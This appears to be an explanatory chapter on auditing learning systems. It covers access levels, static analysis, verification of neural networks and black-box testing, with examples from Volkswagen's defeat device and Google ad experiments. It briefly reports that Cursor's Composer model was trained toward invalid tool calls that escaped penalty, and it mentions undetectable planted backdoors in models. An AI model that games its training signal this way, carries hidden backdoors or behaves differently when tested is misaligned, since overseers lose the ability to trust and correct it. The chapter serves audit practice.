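# Auditing learning systems: white-box, black-box and ex-post methods

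## What an auditor of a learning system can examine

Companies and public bodies use computer systems to approve loans, pick tax returns for inspection, screen travellers and choose which posts appear in a feed. Many of these are learning systems, which get their rule for making decisions from data rather than from a programmer. A training procedure adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit past cases. The code and the current weights together make up the decision rule, which maps inputs to decisions at a given moment. The update rule determines how new data change the weights, and therefore the decision rule. Some operators update the weights a few times a year. Others update them while the system is in use, so two people who apply for a loan on the same afternoon may face different decision rules.

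Auditors try to determine whether a learning system has the properties that its operator claims or the law requires. They can read its code and weights, test its behavior, or review a record of what it did. In each case, they assume that the system they examined is the one that made the decisions in question. This assumption is doubtful for a system that changes itself every few minutes, though it is safe for a program that nobody has changed since the audit.

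### Two older meanings of "audit"

An audit, in the broadest sense, gathers evidence about whether a system has a stated property. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, define it similarly as the evaluation of a system's properties, often against criteria set beforehand. The property must be stated because nobody can gather evidence on whether a lender is fair until someone says what would count as unfair. For example, an auditor can check the property that two applicants who differ only in their postcode receive the same decision. Computer scientists call such a property an invariant if it holds for every possible input.

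An auditor can also examine procedural regularity, which means that the operator judges each person by the same procedure and fixed that procedure before knowing who the person was. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) treat it as the baseline for governing automated decisions, but acknowledge that it does not guarantee that the procedure is good policy; a lender, for example, could apply the same terrible rule to every applicant.

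The word "audit" came to this field from two sources. In social science, it means a field experiment in which the researcher sends matched people through a process and compares the outcomes. Kroll and colleagues cite Ian Ayres's 1991 study of new-car sales, in which women and members of minorities received worse prices than white men even when they used the same negotiation strategy. Comparing the offers revealed this disparity, which knowing how car bargaining works would not have done.

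In computer science, an audit is closer to what an accountant does. The software review standard from IEEE, the engineers' association, defines it as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to applicable regulations, specifications and procedures. Such an audit relies heavily on records to find out whether people followed the proper procedure and whether anyone tampered with the system. The best-known case is electronic voting, which has a substantial research literature.

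The two traditions produce different kinds of knowledge. Ayres needed neither the dealers' cooperation nor their files, but a researcher cannot tell from a price gap alone how it arose. A reviewer of records needs the operator's help, or a legal power to compel it, and may confirm that everyone followed the procedure without learning that it disadvantages a particular group. Policy documents often don't specify which kind of audit they call for. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled understanding of what an "algorithmic audit" is, and Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) lists four distinct approaches that people group under two terms. "Algorithm audit" covers bias audits and regulatory inspections, and "algorithmic impact assessment" covers risk assessments and impact evaluations.

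### A lender with three weights

A small invented case makes it possible to compare the methods on the same numbers. The example lender is an online lending system that knows two things about each applicant: income, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a postcode flag, which is 1 if the applicant lives in one of a list of marked postcodes and 0 otherwise. It computes

score = w0 + w1 × income + w2 × postcode flag

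and approves the loan if the score is 0.5 or above. The starting weights are w0 = 0.20, w1 = 0.50 and w2 = −0.05.

Two applicants both have an income of 0.8. The one without the flag scores 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.60. The one with the flag scores 0.05 less, which is 0.55. Both get a loan, so the lender's decisions are equal but its scores are not. Whether this is a problem depends on which property the auditor is checking.

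The lender also learns. After each approved loan, every weight changes by

0.1 × (outcome − score) × the weight's input

where the outcome is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The input for w1 is the income, the input for w2 is the flag, and the input for w0 is always 1. (Engineers know this as the least-mean-squares rule, one of the oldest in machine learning.) If the unflagged applicant repays, the outcome exceeds the score by 0.40, so w0 rises by 0.04 to 0.24 and w1 rises by 0.032 to 0.532. The postcode weight stays at −0.05, because this applicant's flag was 0. A default would have pushed w0 and w1 down instead.

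The example assumes that the lender knows the outcome at once, whereas a real lender waits months or years to see whether a borrower repays. Refused applicants do not change the weights, because the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid. This is realistic, and it means that the lender's past refusals shape the data from which it learns.

### Code, update rule, weights and record

"Auditing the algorithm" can mean examining any of at least four different things, and access to one does not guarantee an auditor access to the others.

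The code is the part that programmers wrote. The example lender's code contains the scoring formula, the threshold of 0.5 and the instruction to adjust the weights after each loan. It need not contain the numbers 0.20, 0.50 and −0.05, which may be in a separate file. Kroll and colleagues remark that a reviewer learns very little about a machine-learning system from source code alone, because the code shows the learning method and not the rule that the method derived from the data. Even an ordinary program's behaviour can depend on things outside its code, such as the time of day, the version of other software it calls, or what else is running on the machine.

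Together, the code and the current weights give an auditor the lender's complete current decision rule. A snapshot is a stored copy of the weights at one moment, and for a system that learns, it is nearly useless without a date.

The update rule is usually part of the code, but it deserves separate treatment because it determines decision rules that do not exist yet. A fault in it may be hard to trace from any single set of weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a fault in the training of Composer, the code editor Cursor's coding model. Composer can call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the company trains it on users' reactions. The training procedure at first discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples carried no penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards making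 invalid calls on tasks where it would probably have failed. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Someone who tested the model before the fix might have noticed the invalid calls, but the cause lay in how the company selected data for the next update.

The fourth object is the record, or audit log, which lists time-stamped inputs, decisions and changes to the system. For the example lender, a full entry would give the applicant's income and flag, the score, the decision, the outcome and the weights before and after. An auditor who has the code, a starting snapshot and a complete log can attempt a replay, running the recorded events again to see whether they reproduce the recorded decisions. Of the four objects, only the record concerns what happened to actual people. It is also the easiest to falsify, since a log is an ordinary file. One defence is a commitment,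 a cryptographic value that binds its maker to a piece of data without revealing it. If a lender publishes a commitment to its current weights, an auditor can tell if it later substitutes different ones.

### Access, running and timing

Audit methods differ in what the auditor may see, whether anyone runs the system, and when the evidence arises. Long-standing terms from software engineering and law describe all three distinctions, though writers on the subject often conflate them. Two 2017 law-review articles, *Accountable Algorithms* and Desai and Kroll's *Trust But Verify*, use these terms to build a framework for overseeing automated decisions. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll is an author of both.

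An auditor with black-box access sees only the system's inputs and outputs. An auditor with white-box access also sees some or all of its internals, such as code, weights and intermediate calculations. In the lender example, an auditor with black-box access might submit an income of 0.8 with the flag set and see "approved", but not the value of 0.55 behind that decision.

Static analysis examines code or weights without running the system, while dynamic analysis examines what the system does when it runs. Kroll and colleagues divide dynamic methods by who picks the inputs. An analyst may observe the program in the field with whatever inputs arrive, or may choose inputs and submit them, which they regard as more powerful. In the lender example, an analyst who only observes has to wait until two people with the same income and different flags happen to apply, but one who can submit inputs can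 test such a pair in a minute.

The two articles classify white-box testing differently. *Accountable Algorithms* treats black-box and white-box testing as two kinds of dynamic testing, separate from static analysis. In its usage, white-box testing means running the program on test cases that the analyst designed from knowledge of its internals. Desai and Kroll instead apply static and dynamic analysis in both black-box and white-box settings, so the analyst's level of access is independent of whether the analyst runs the program.

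The second arrangement is more convenient for learning systems, even though one of its four combinations is nearly empty, because an auditor who can neither look inside a system nor run it has only documents and old outputs to study. The difference is mostly one of classification, but it can cause confusion. A regulator who demands a "white-box audit" may expect someone to read the code, run tests based on it, or both. The term "white-box testing" is best kept for testing in which knowledge of the internals guides the choice of tests, or in which the tester measures the internals while the system runs. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs.

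Audit methods also differ in timing. Kroll and colleagues distinguish ex-ante approaches, which aim to show that a decision process works as expected, from ex-post approaches, which begin once the system has made decisions. Technologists mostly study ex-ante approaches, while courts and oversight bodies mostly use ex-post ones. An ex-post audit reviews the evidence a system left about decisions it has already made. The central proposal of *Accountable Algorithms* is to combine the two approaches by using engineering tools at the design stage, so that the system leaves useful evidence for a later reviewer.

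The same article also describes static and dynamic methods as "after-the-fact assessments". The term can mislead, because here it means after the system is built. Both methods take a finished design as given, and an auditor can use either of them before the system has judged any applicants.

Log review shows why it helps to keep the three distinctions separate. It is ex post because the decisions have already been made, and Kroll and colleagues class it as dynamic because the program writes the log while it runs. It can be black-box or white-box, depending on whether the log holds only applications and decisions or the weights as well. Unlike an ordinary program, a learning system changes as it is used, so an auditor presenting evidence from "before use" has to specify the version examined. An audit of the starting weights comes before the first loan, while an audit of the weights at noon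 comes after the morning's loans and before the afternoon's.

### How often real systems change

How serious that complication is depends on how often the weights change. In some systems they do not change at all after release. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, filtered its suggestions with a small learned model (Jackson and Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a score between 0 and 1. It took eleven inputs, including the programming language and the characters just before the user's cursor, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15 per cent. The filter differs from the example lender's design only in that it converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, has more inputs and does not learn after release. Until its maker ships new weights,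 a filter of this kind always gives the same inputs the same score.

One of those eleven inputs, however, was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so the filter's behaviour could vary with what had just happened even though its weights were fixed. Other systems depend much more on the past because they keep a memory that they consult for each decision. Many spam filters, for example, check each message against a list of banned terms, addresses and computers. The most widely used such list comes from an outside organisation, Spamhaus. When the list changes, a filter may block a message identical to one it delivered the day before, with no change to its program. A chat assistant that stores notes about its users raises the same issue on a larger scale, since an auditor who copied only the weights would miss the notes. A useful snapshot of such systems has to include the memory.

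Most large commercial models are retrained periodically. Jackson and Jain wrote in September 2025 that most language model providers train on static datasets and give users a new model only in a named release every few months. Copilot's code completions seem to follow the same broad pattern. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a series of custom models that the company has revised in response to developer feedback. Each version's weights stay fixed between releases, so an auditor has weeks to study it. Systems also change without retraining. Kroll and colleagues note that engineers regularly alter search rankings, spam rules and ad selection by hand, often because users have begun to game them.

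Cursor does something much faster with Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion that a user accepts or rejects becomes training data. In Jackson and Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training for a higher reward therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion when it estimates that the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and to show nothing otherwise. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

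Cursor updates Tab this quickly because its training method's estimate of how to improve the model is valid only for data that the current model produced. After each update, the company has to put the new version in front of users before it can take the next step. Rolling out a version and collecting that data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. An audit of how often Tab interrupts its users would have gone out of date during this process.

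In March 2026 Cursor described a similar arrangement for Composer, with a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, it could release four versions in a day, as many as a provider with a quarterly schedule releases in a year. Cursor runs a set of tests on each candidate before release.

Even so, neither model is an online learner in the strict sense. Online learning means updating the weights after each decision or outcome, instead of in occasional retraining. Kroll and colleagues describe systems that do this, while Jackson and Jain use "online" more loosely. If Tab's requests came in evenly through the day, between 25 and 33 million would arrive during one cycle. A single set of weights would handle them all, so an auditor who obtained the right snapshot could in principle say something about every one of those decisions. The example lender is an online learner in the strict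 sense, and each set of weights lasts only until the next approved loan, so a snapshot covers only the decisions made before then.

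## Static analysis: what code and weights show without being run

Static analysis starts from a program's conditional statements, which do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. An analyst who traces which inputs satisfy which conditions can group all possible inputs by how the program treats them. The example lender has only one condition, a score of at least 0.5, so a little algebra is enough. With the starting weights, an applicant without the postcode flag scores 0.20 + 0.50 × income and needs an income of 0.6 to reach 0.5. An applicant with the flag scores 0.05 less and needs an income of 0.7.

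Applicants with incomes from 0.6 up to 0.7 therefore get a loan or a refusal depending on where they live. At an income of 0.65, the scores are 0.525 and 0.475. Comparing the two applicants with an income of 0.8 would not have revealed this, because the lender approved both.

The same algebra proves invariants, which are properties that hold for every possible applicant. Income lies between 0 and 1, so all scores lie between 0.15 and 0.70. The weight on income is positive, so among applicants with the same flag, the lender never approves one and refuses another with a higher income. The income of 0.65 is a counterexample to the claim that postcode makes no difference to the decision, because at that income it does.

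Sorting inputs into classes also reduces the testing needed later. Kroll and colleagues point out that if static analysis establishes that a program behaves identically for every input in a class, an analyst can test one input and infer how the program handles the others.

### Heartbleed

Real programs have thousands of conditions, and reading them is much less reliable than the lender example suggests. In April 2014 engineers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. One computer could send another a short message, claim that the message was much longer, and ask for it back. The receiving program never compared the claimed length with the real one, so it returned as many bytes as the sender had claimed, including whatever lay next to the message in memory, which could be passwords or encryption keys.

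This was a common type of error, and anyone could read the code, yet it passed the project's review and went unnoticed for two years. Kroll and colleagues add that the best commercial tools for finding this class of error also missed it, because its structure differed subtly from the patterns they had been built to recognise. Some programming languages prevent the mistake by not letting a program read memory outside the data it is handling. Aviation engineers use related techniques to prove that guidance software never crashes. In both cases the assurance comes from how people wrote the program, so a reviewer who receives finished code in an unsafe language doesn't have it.

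Nobody had tried to hide Heartbleed, but programmers can be very good at hiding flaws deliberately. The Underhanded C Contest invites them to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but miscounts votes or leaks data. In a real case, someone inserted unauthorised code into Juniper's NetScreen security devices, and it escaped expert review for years.

### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars show what static analysis can do against a deliberate fault, and what it needed first. Regulators test a car's emissions on rollers, at speeds set by a published schedule. Volkswagen's software recognised the schedule and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

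Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* recounts how suspicion arose from driving tests of a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5, which West Virginia University carried out for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The EPA and its Californian counterpart, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), then investigated. Volkswagen admitted using the device in September 2015 after both regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Investigators could discover the cheating without the engine software, but they needed it to learn how the cars cheated and which ones did.

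In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues answered those questions by analysing firmware, the software stored in the engine's control unit. They used official update files, as well as documents and firmware images that car enthusiasts trade online. The decisive variable was labelled "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that someone searching for emissions tests would not have noticed. The program set this variable when the engine started, under conditions that almost any car would meet, such as a coolant temperature between −50 and 140 °C. It then compared the distance travelled with stored pairs of curves, which gave an upper and a lower limit for each moment since the start. While the distance stayed between at least one pair of curves, the car might be on the rollers. Once it had gone outside every pair, the program ruled out a test and switched to its normal driving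 settings.

The team then built a tool, CurveDiff, to look for this design in other firmware. It works in four steps:

1. It translates the machine code into readable instructions.
2. It rewrites them so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes it possible to trace where every value came from and where it goes.
3. It looks for pairs of curve look-ups that take the same input (time since the start), use different curves, and feed into a check that one value (distance) lies between the two results.
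4. It extracts the curves and compares them with the official test schedules, after converting the schedules from speed to distance.

The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images. It analysed 924, taking under two minutes each on average; 20 timed out and 19 failed to load. It flagged 406, or 44 per cent of those analysed, as containing a potential defeat device. For 247 of these, the team also confirmed automatically that the acoustic condition changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces nitrogen oxides. The figure of 247 is a lower bound, because the tool examined only this subsystem.

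The count is little evidence about devices of a different design. Contag and colleagues also found one of these by hand, in the Fiat 500X. Under its "homologation" schedule, the car could start cleaning its nitrogen oxide trap only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, roughly the length of a standard test. The schedule used a timer and no curves, so CurveDiff would have missed it. CurveDiff also examines each function separately, so it can miss a check spread over several. As with Heartbleed, automated search found what someone already knew how to describe, but this time the researchers knew from road tests and an admission that there was something to look for.

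### Code without weights

The engine study also shows how code alone can mislead. Bosch, the supplier, wrote the software, and the researchers found no evidence that the car makers wrote any of it. The car makers set its constants, including the points on the curves. Of the 406 flagged images, 73 had no active curves, because someone had set the curves to values that no journey could match. These cars had the code for a defeat device, but its test detection was turned off, and only the constants showed this.

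A learning system takes this division much further, since no engineer chooses the constants one by one. The example lender's code would be the same whether the lender ignored postcodes (w2 = 0), refused everyone from a marked postcode (w2 = −1), or favoured those applicants, so an auditor cannot tell from the code alone which lender is in operation.

Code alone can still support findings about how the lender learns, and these findings hold for any weights. The update rule skips refused applicants and multiplies the change in the postcode weight, w2, by the flag, so only flagged borrowers who received a loan can change that weight. As long as the lender refuses every flagged applicant, no repayment can correct an error in w2, and an auditor could report this as a defect.

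Once the weights are disclosed, an auditor has the complete decision rule and can do every calculation at the start of this discussion of the lender. The first of two remaining limits is that the results apply only to the weights at the time of disclosure. After an unflagged borrower with an income of 0.8 repays, the income thresholds fall from 0.6 and 0.7 to about 0.49 and 0.58. A person with an income of 0.65 now gets a loan in either postcode, but people with incomes between the new thresholds get one only in the postcode with the lower threshold.

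Size also limits static analysis. Each of the lender's three weights multiplies a named input, so a person can read w2 = −0.05 as a penalty on certain postcodes. Bosch's constants were also named and documented. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, so most of its weights multiply the results of earlier sums. Because a single weight usually has no meaning that an auditor could write down, having the complete rule is far from enough to understand it.

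### Verifying a neural network

Formal verification avoids this problem because it can prove a property of a network without explaining the network. The auditor supplies the weights, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then searches for an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. In the lender's case, the auditor might check whether any income between 0 and 1 leads to approval without the flag and refusal with it. An income of 0.65 does.

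Verifiers commonly work with bounds. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that postcode never moves the lender's score by more than 0.06. A simple verifier computes that unflagged applicants score between 0.20 and 0.70 and flagged ones between 0.15 and 0.65. The largest difference consistent with those ranges is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, so the proof fails, although the true difference is always 0.05. The bound is too loose because the calculation does not require the two applicants to have the same income. If the verifier splits the incomes into ten equal bands and analyses each one separately, the bound falls to 0.10. With a hundred bands it falls to 0.055, and the proof succeeds. This procedure, called branch and bound, gives tighter bounds but takes more computing time.

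In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. NP-complete means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The difficulty arises because each ReLU has two cases. The team worked on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many of these can never occur, and a good verifier rules out huge numbers of them at once. The theorem concerns the worst case, so an auditor cannot use it to predict how long a particular network will take to verify.

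Researchers still use those aircraft networks as a test. They appear among the problems described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon in July 2026. The competition set 3,618 questions about 553 networks, and the range of sizes was wide:

| Problem set | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Questions |
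|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

The table lists the networks that competitors had to attempt, whether or not any verifier succeeded. A verifier that ran out of time on a question scored nothing for it. The 18 questions about the largest network had a combined time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. Even that network is small compared with a language model such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

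The scope of each question matters at least as much as the size of the network. A typical question about an image classifier is whether any change to one picture, below a small limit, would alter the label. A proof covers only that picture and those small changes to it. With five inputs, as in the aircraft system, a single question can cover a large part of the possible inputs. Scoring systems for loans or benefits often have a few dozen inputs, which makes them closer to the aircraft system than to an image classifier.

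Many fairness questions compare two applicants, which means applying the same network twice, and the competition's standard language for writing questions could not express this until 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version that allows several networks in one question. All the problem sets in the main part of the competition used both versions.

A proof can also describe a slightly different system from the one in use, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. An applicant whose exact score is 0.5 could get a loan on one machine and a refusal on another that adds the terms in a different order. For 2026, the organisers decided to run every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that cases very close to a boundary could still have different results elsewhere. An auditor who relies on a proof near a threshold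 should ask which machine and software the lender uses.

Verification checks only the properties that someone thinks to specify. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can in some cases plant a flaw that no efficient procedure can detect, even with access to all the weights.

### Why no checker works for every program

Lawyers and computer scientists sometimes make the broader claim, based on a theorem, that nobody can build a general tool for checking software.

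1. No procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem.
2. Some properties of a program's behaviour are non-trivial, meaning that some programs have them and others don't.
3. A procedure that settled a non-trivial property for every program could be used to solve the halting problem.
4. Therefore no procedure settles a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. This is Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953.

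In the 1930s, Alan Turing established the first premise, that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program stops on that input. Suppose such a program existed, and call it Oracle. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs Oracle to check whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if Oracle outputs yes and stops if Oracle outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Oracle predicts. Oracle is wrong in either case, so it cannot exist.

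Examples are enough to establish the second premise. The property "never gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in postcode" is non-trivial because a lender that ignores postcodes has it and the example lender does not.

For the third premise, suppose a checker could settle the postcode property for every program. Take any program P and input x, and write a new lending program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then applies the example lender's starting rule. If P stops on x, the new program goes on to treat some applicants differently by postcode. If P never stops, the new program never decides anything, so it never gives two applicants different decisions. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore show whether P stops on x, without anyone having to run the new program. Since the halting problem has no solution, the checker cannot exist.

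The same proof works for other properties if the rule at the end of the program is changed. A program that never answers either has the property or lacks it, and the added rule must be one for which the opposite is true.

The argument is valid, but it rules out only a tool that works on every program. Deven Desai, who co-wrote *Trust But Verify*, gives the example of crashes in his slides, *Algorithms and the Law*. He notes that no tool can detect every possible crash in every program, but adds that this is no excuse, since computer science has many ways to reduce the problem. A checker may still work perfectly on a great many programs, including the one the auditor cares about.

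Kroll and colleagues state that analysts can often establish specific invariants for restricted classes of programs, which is consistent with Rice's theorem. At one point they go further and conclude that observers can never be certain that a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. The theorem does not support this conclusion, and the example lender contradicts it. Nobody designed the lender to keep its scores between 0.15 and 0.70, but two lines of arithmetic prove that its starting weights do so.

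Another objection is that the theorem does not apply to many audits. A trained model with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so the halting problem does not arise. If the model has a finite number of possible inputs, an auditor can in principle try them all. If the lender records income to two decimal places, there are 101 possible incomes and two values of the flag, which makes 202 possible applicants, and a laptop can check them all in less than a second.

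The usual reply is that checking every input would take too much computation. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size in research, has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each. That makes about 10^1888 possible pictures, far too many for any computer to try. Verifiers instead reason about whole regions of inputs, but the result of Katz and colleagues means that this too can require too much computation. The same reply applies to ordinary programs, whose behaviour on any physical computer is strictly speaking decidable because memory is finite, but this doesn't help in practice.

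Each side is right about some systems. The objection holds completely for a small scoring rule with fixed weights, and an operator who cites undecidability as a reason not to check one is making an excuse. A large image or language model is hard to check, but the obstacles are the amount of computation required and the difficulty of stating the property. Learning makes the amount of computation a problem even for the small lender. If a computer stores each of the three weights as a 64-bit number, there are 2^192 possible sets of weights, or about 6 × 10^57, and each set is its own decision rule. An auditor can't check them one by one, but a designer can restrict the updates so that they preserve a chosen property.

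### Missed faults and false alarms

A checker that takes any program as input and always finishes will therefore get some cases wrong or give no answer. Its designers can choose which kind of error it makes. A cautious checker approves a program only when it has a proof, so it never approves a faulty one, but it raises false alarms about good ones. The verifier that treated all incomes as a single band raised a false alarm when it could not rule out a postcode effect of 0.55. The opposite kind of checker reports a fault only when it has found one, so its reports are reliable, but the absence of a report is weak evidence that a program has no faults.

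Whether an analysis should risk more false alarms or more missed defects depends on the harm each would do. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine whose manufacturer vouched for its software, in which a subtle bug caused six accidents and three deaths. Weeks spent on false alarms would have been a minor burden by comparison. Someone who screens a thousand firmware images in order to accuse a car maker has more reason to avoid false alarms. CurveDiff suited that task because it looked for a match with known test schedules, which is hard for a manufacturer to explain away, but it missed devices like Fiat's.

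In the verification competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. If a verifier is right with probability p, guessing gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, so it beats giving no answer only when p is above 93.75 per cent. Even so, one entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reported that a property held after sampling a network's outputs, which cannot prove it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

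An auditor who receives such answers should treat the two kinds differently. Anyone can check a claimed fault by running the input that comes with it, but a claimed proof depends on the verifier, which is a complicated program and may have bugs. Ladner and colleagues explain that when entrants disagreed, the organisers put the burden on the one that claimed a violation, since it could settle the matter with a valid counterexample. A lender's auditor could apply the same rule to a dispute between two experts.

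Tool builders use "sound" and "complete" in two conflicting ways. In neural network verification, a sound tool never declares a faulty system correct, so it misses no faults of the kind it checks, and a complete tool can prove every true property, so it raises no false alarms. People who build bug-finding tools sometimes swap the terms, calling a tool sound if every bug it reports is real and complete if it reports every bug. Both usages make sense, because the first treats "this program is correct" as the claim that needs support and the second treats "this program has a bug" as the claim. If a vendor promises a regulator a "sound" audit tool, the contract should state whether that means the tool misses no faults or raises no false alarms.

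## Black-box testing: what inputs and outputs show

Even if a lender keeps its code and weights secret, it must answer applications, and each answer is evidence about its decision rule. Black-box testing uses only this evidence. An auditor can collect it by observing the lender's decisions on real applications or by submitting made-up ones. The calculations here assume that the example lender keeps its starting weights throughout, so test applications don't change the rule being tested.

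### Watching applicants and inventing them

Real applicants differ in many ways at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. Suppose that incomes are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 for people without the postcode flag, and between 0 and 0.8 for people with it. The lender requires an income of at least 0.6 from unflagged applicants and 0.7 from flagged ones, so an auditor who watches the decisions sees approval rates of 50 and 12.5 per cent. If the lender dropped its postcode penalty, the flagged group's rate would rise only to 25 per cent. The penalty therefore accounts for a third of the gap and the difference in incomes for the rest, but the auditor cannot work this out from the approval rates alone.

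An auditor who also saw the incomes could compare people who earn the same. But real lenders use many more variables, and an outsider may not know which ones.

A paired test avoids the problem. The auditor submits two applications that differ in only one attribute, so only that attribute can explain a difference in the decisions. With an income of 0.65, the example lender approves the unflagged application and refuses the flagged one. Because this lender always gives the same answer to the same application, a single mismatch proves that postcode affects its decisions.

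The auditor needs few tests to find a mismatch. If the auditor draws incomes at random between 0 and 1, one pair in ten falls between the two thresholds. Twenty-nine pairs then give a 95 per cent chance of at least one mismatch, since 0.9^29 is about 0.05. Without pairing, the auditor would have to compare approval rates of 40 and 30 per cent in two separate groups. That would take about 356 applications per group for just an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

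Choosing each application based on earlier answers is even more efficient. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that this approach makes an audit more likely to catch a violation at any given rate of false alarms. An auditor of the lender could try an unflagged income of 0.5, then 0.75 after the refusal, then 0.625 after the approval, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven applications locate the threshold to within 0.01, and seven more do the same for flagged applicants. This shortcut assumes that a higher income never hurts an applicant, which the auditor can prove from the weights but not from fourteen answers.

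Paired tests can also miss differences in approval rates between groups. If the lender ignored the postcode flag, every pair would match, yet in the population described above it would still approve 50 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other. US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means intentional discrimination or applying different rules to different groups, from disparate impact, which means that the results differ between groups. Paired tests give evidence about disparate treatment, and comparing approval rates gives evidence about disparate impact.

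### Google's job advertisements

Advertising systems are harder to test than the example lender, because two identical users can see different ads for reasons that have nothing to do with them. One mismatched pair proves nothing there, so the auditor needs many users and a way to rule out chance. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built a tool called AdFisher for this purpose and used it to study Google's ads. Their best-known experiment, from May 2014, worked as follows:

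1. AdFisher opened ten fresh browsers at a time, with no history, on a single machine. Each one simulated a new user.
2. It set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for five of them, chosen at random, and to male for the other five.
3. All ten visited the 100 most popular employment websites and then collected the text ads that Google placed on the Times of India's site.
4. The tool repeated this for 100 blocks of ten, which gave 1,000 simulated users and 43,393 ads.

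The blocks were necessary because the supply of ads changes over time. Comparing users only with others in the same block kept those changes from looking like an effect of gender.

The researchers trained a classifier to guess users' gender settings from the ads they saw, without deciding in advance which ads to look for. After training on 900 users, it was right for 93 per cent of the remaining 100, compared with about half for random guessing. To check that this was not luck, the researchers shuffled the gender labels within blocks a million times and counted how often the classifier scored as well on the shuffled labels. The resulting p-value, the probability of such a score if gender had no effect, was below 0.00005, even after correcting for the five gender experiments they ran.

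The classifier relied most on two ads for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the classifier was right only 55 per cent of the time, which was not statistically significant. The two ads were shown only 48 times, down from 2,170, though all 48 showings went to male users. Of the five gender experiments, only the one in May gave a significant result. The finding therefore holds for one advertiser's campaign at one time and is weak evidence about job advertising in general.

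Another of their findings was more robust. Simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse saw ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, while users who had not visited them never saw one. The difference was significant in all four versions of the experiment. Yet Google's settings page, which was supposed to tell users about their advertising profiles, listed no interests for either group. The auditors checked Google's account of its system against the system's behaviour without seeing any code.

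Datta and colleagues showed that the gender setting changed the ads, but they could not show how. The advertiser might have asked for men, or for a characteristic correlated with being a man. Google's software might have learned that men clicked on the ad more often, without anyone intending the result. The researchers would have blamed different parties depending on the cause, and a regulator would need different remedies. They also acknowledged that their simulated users were not a random sample of real ones, and that finding no effect would not show that none existed.

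### Language models that score job applicants

Language models are easier to audit in this way because anyone with an account can send them thousands of queries without an advertiser in between. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned gender and race to the candidates on about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, then asked five widely used models to score the CVs. In a sample this large, random assignment makes the groups comparable, as pairing does.

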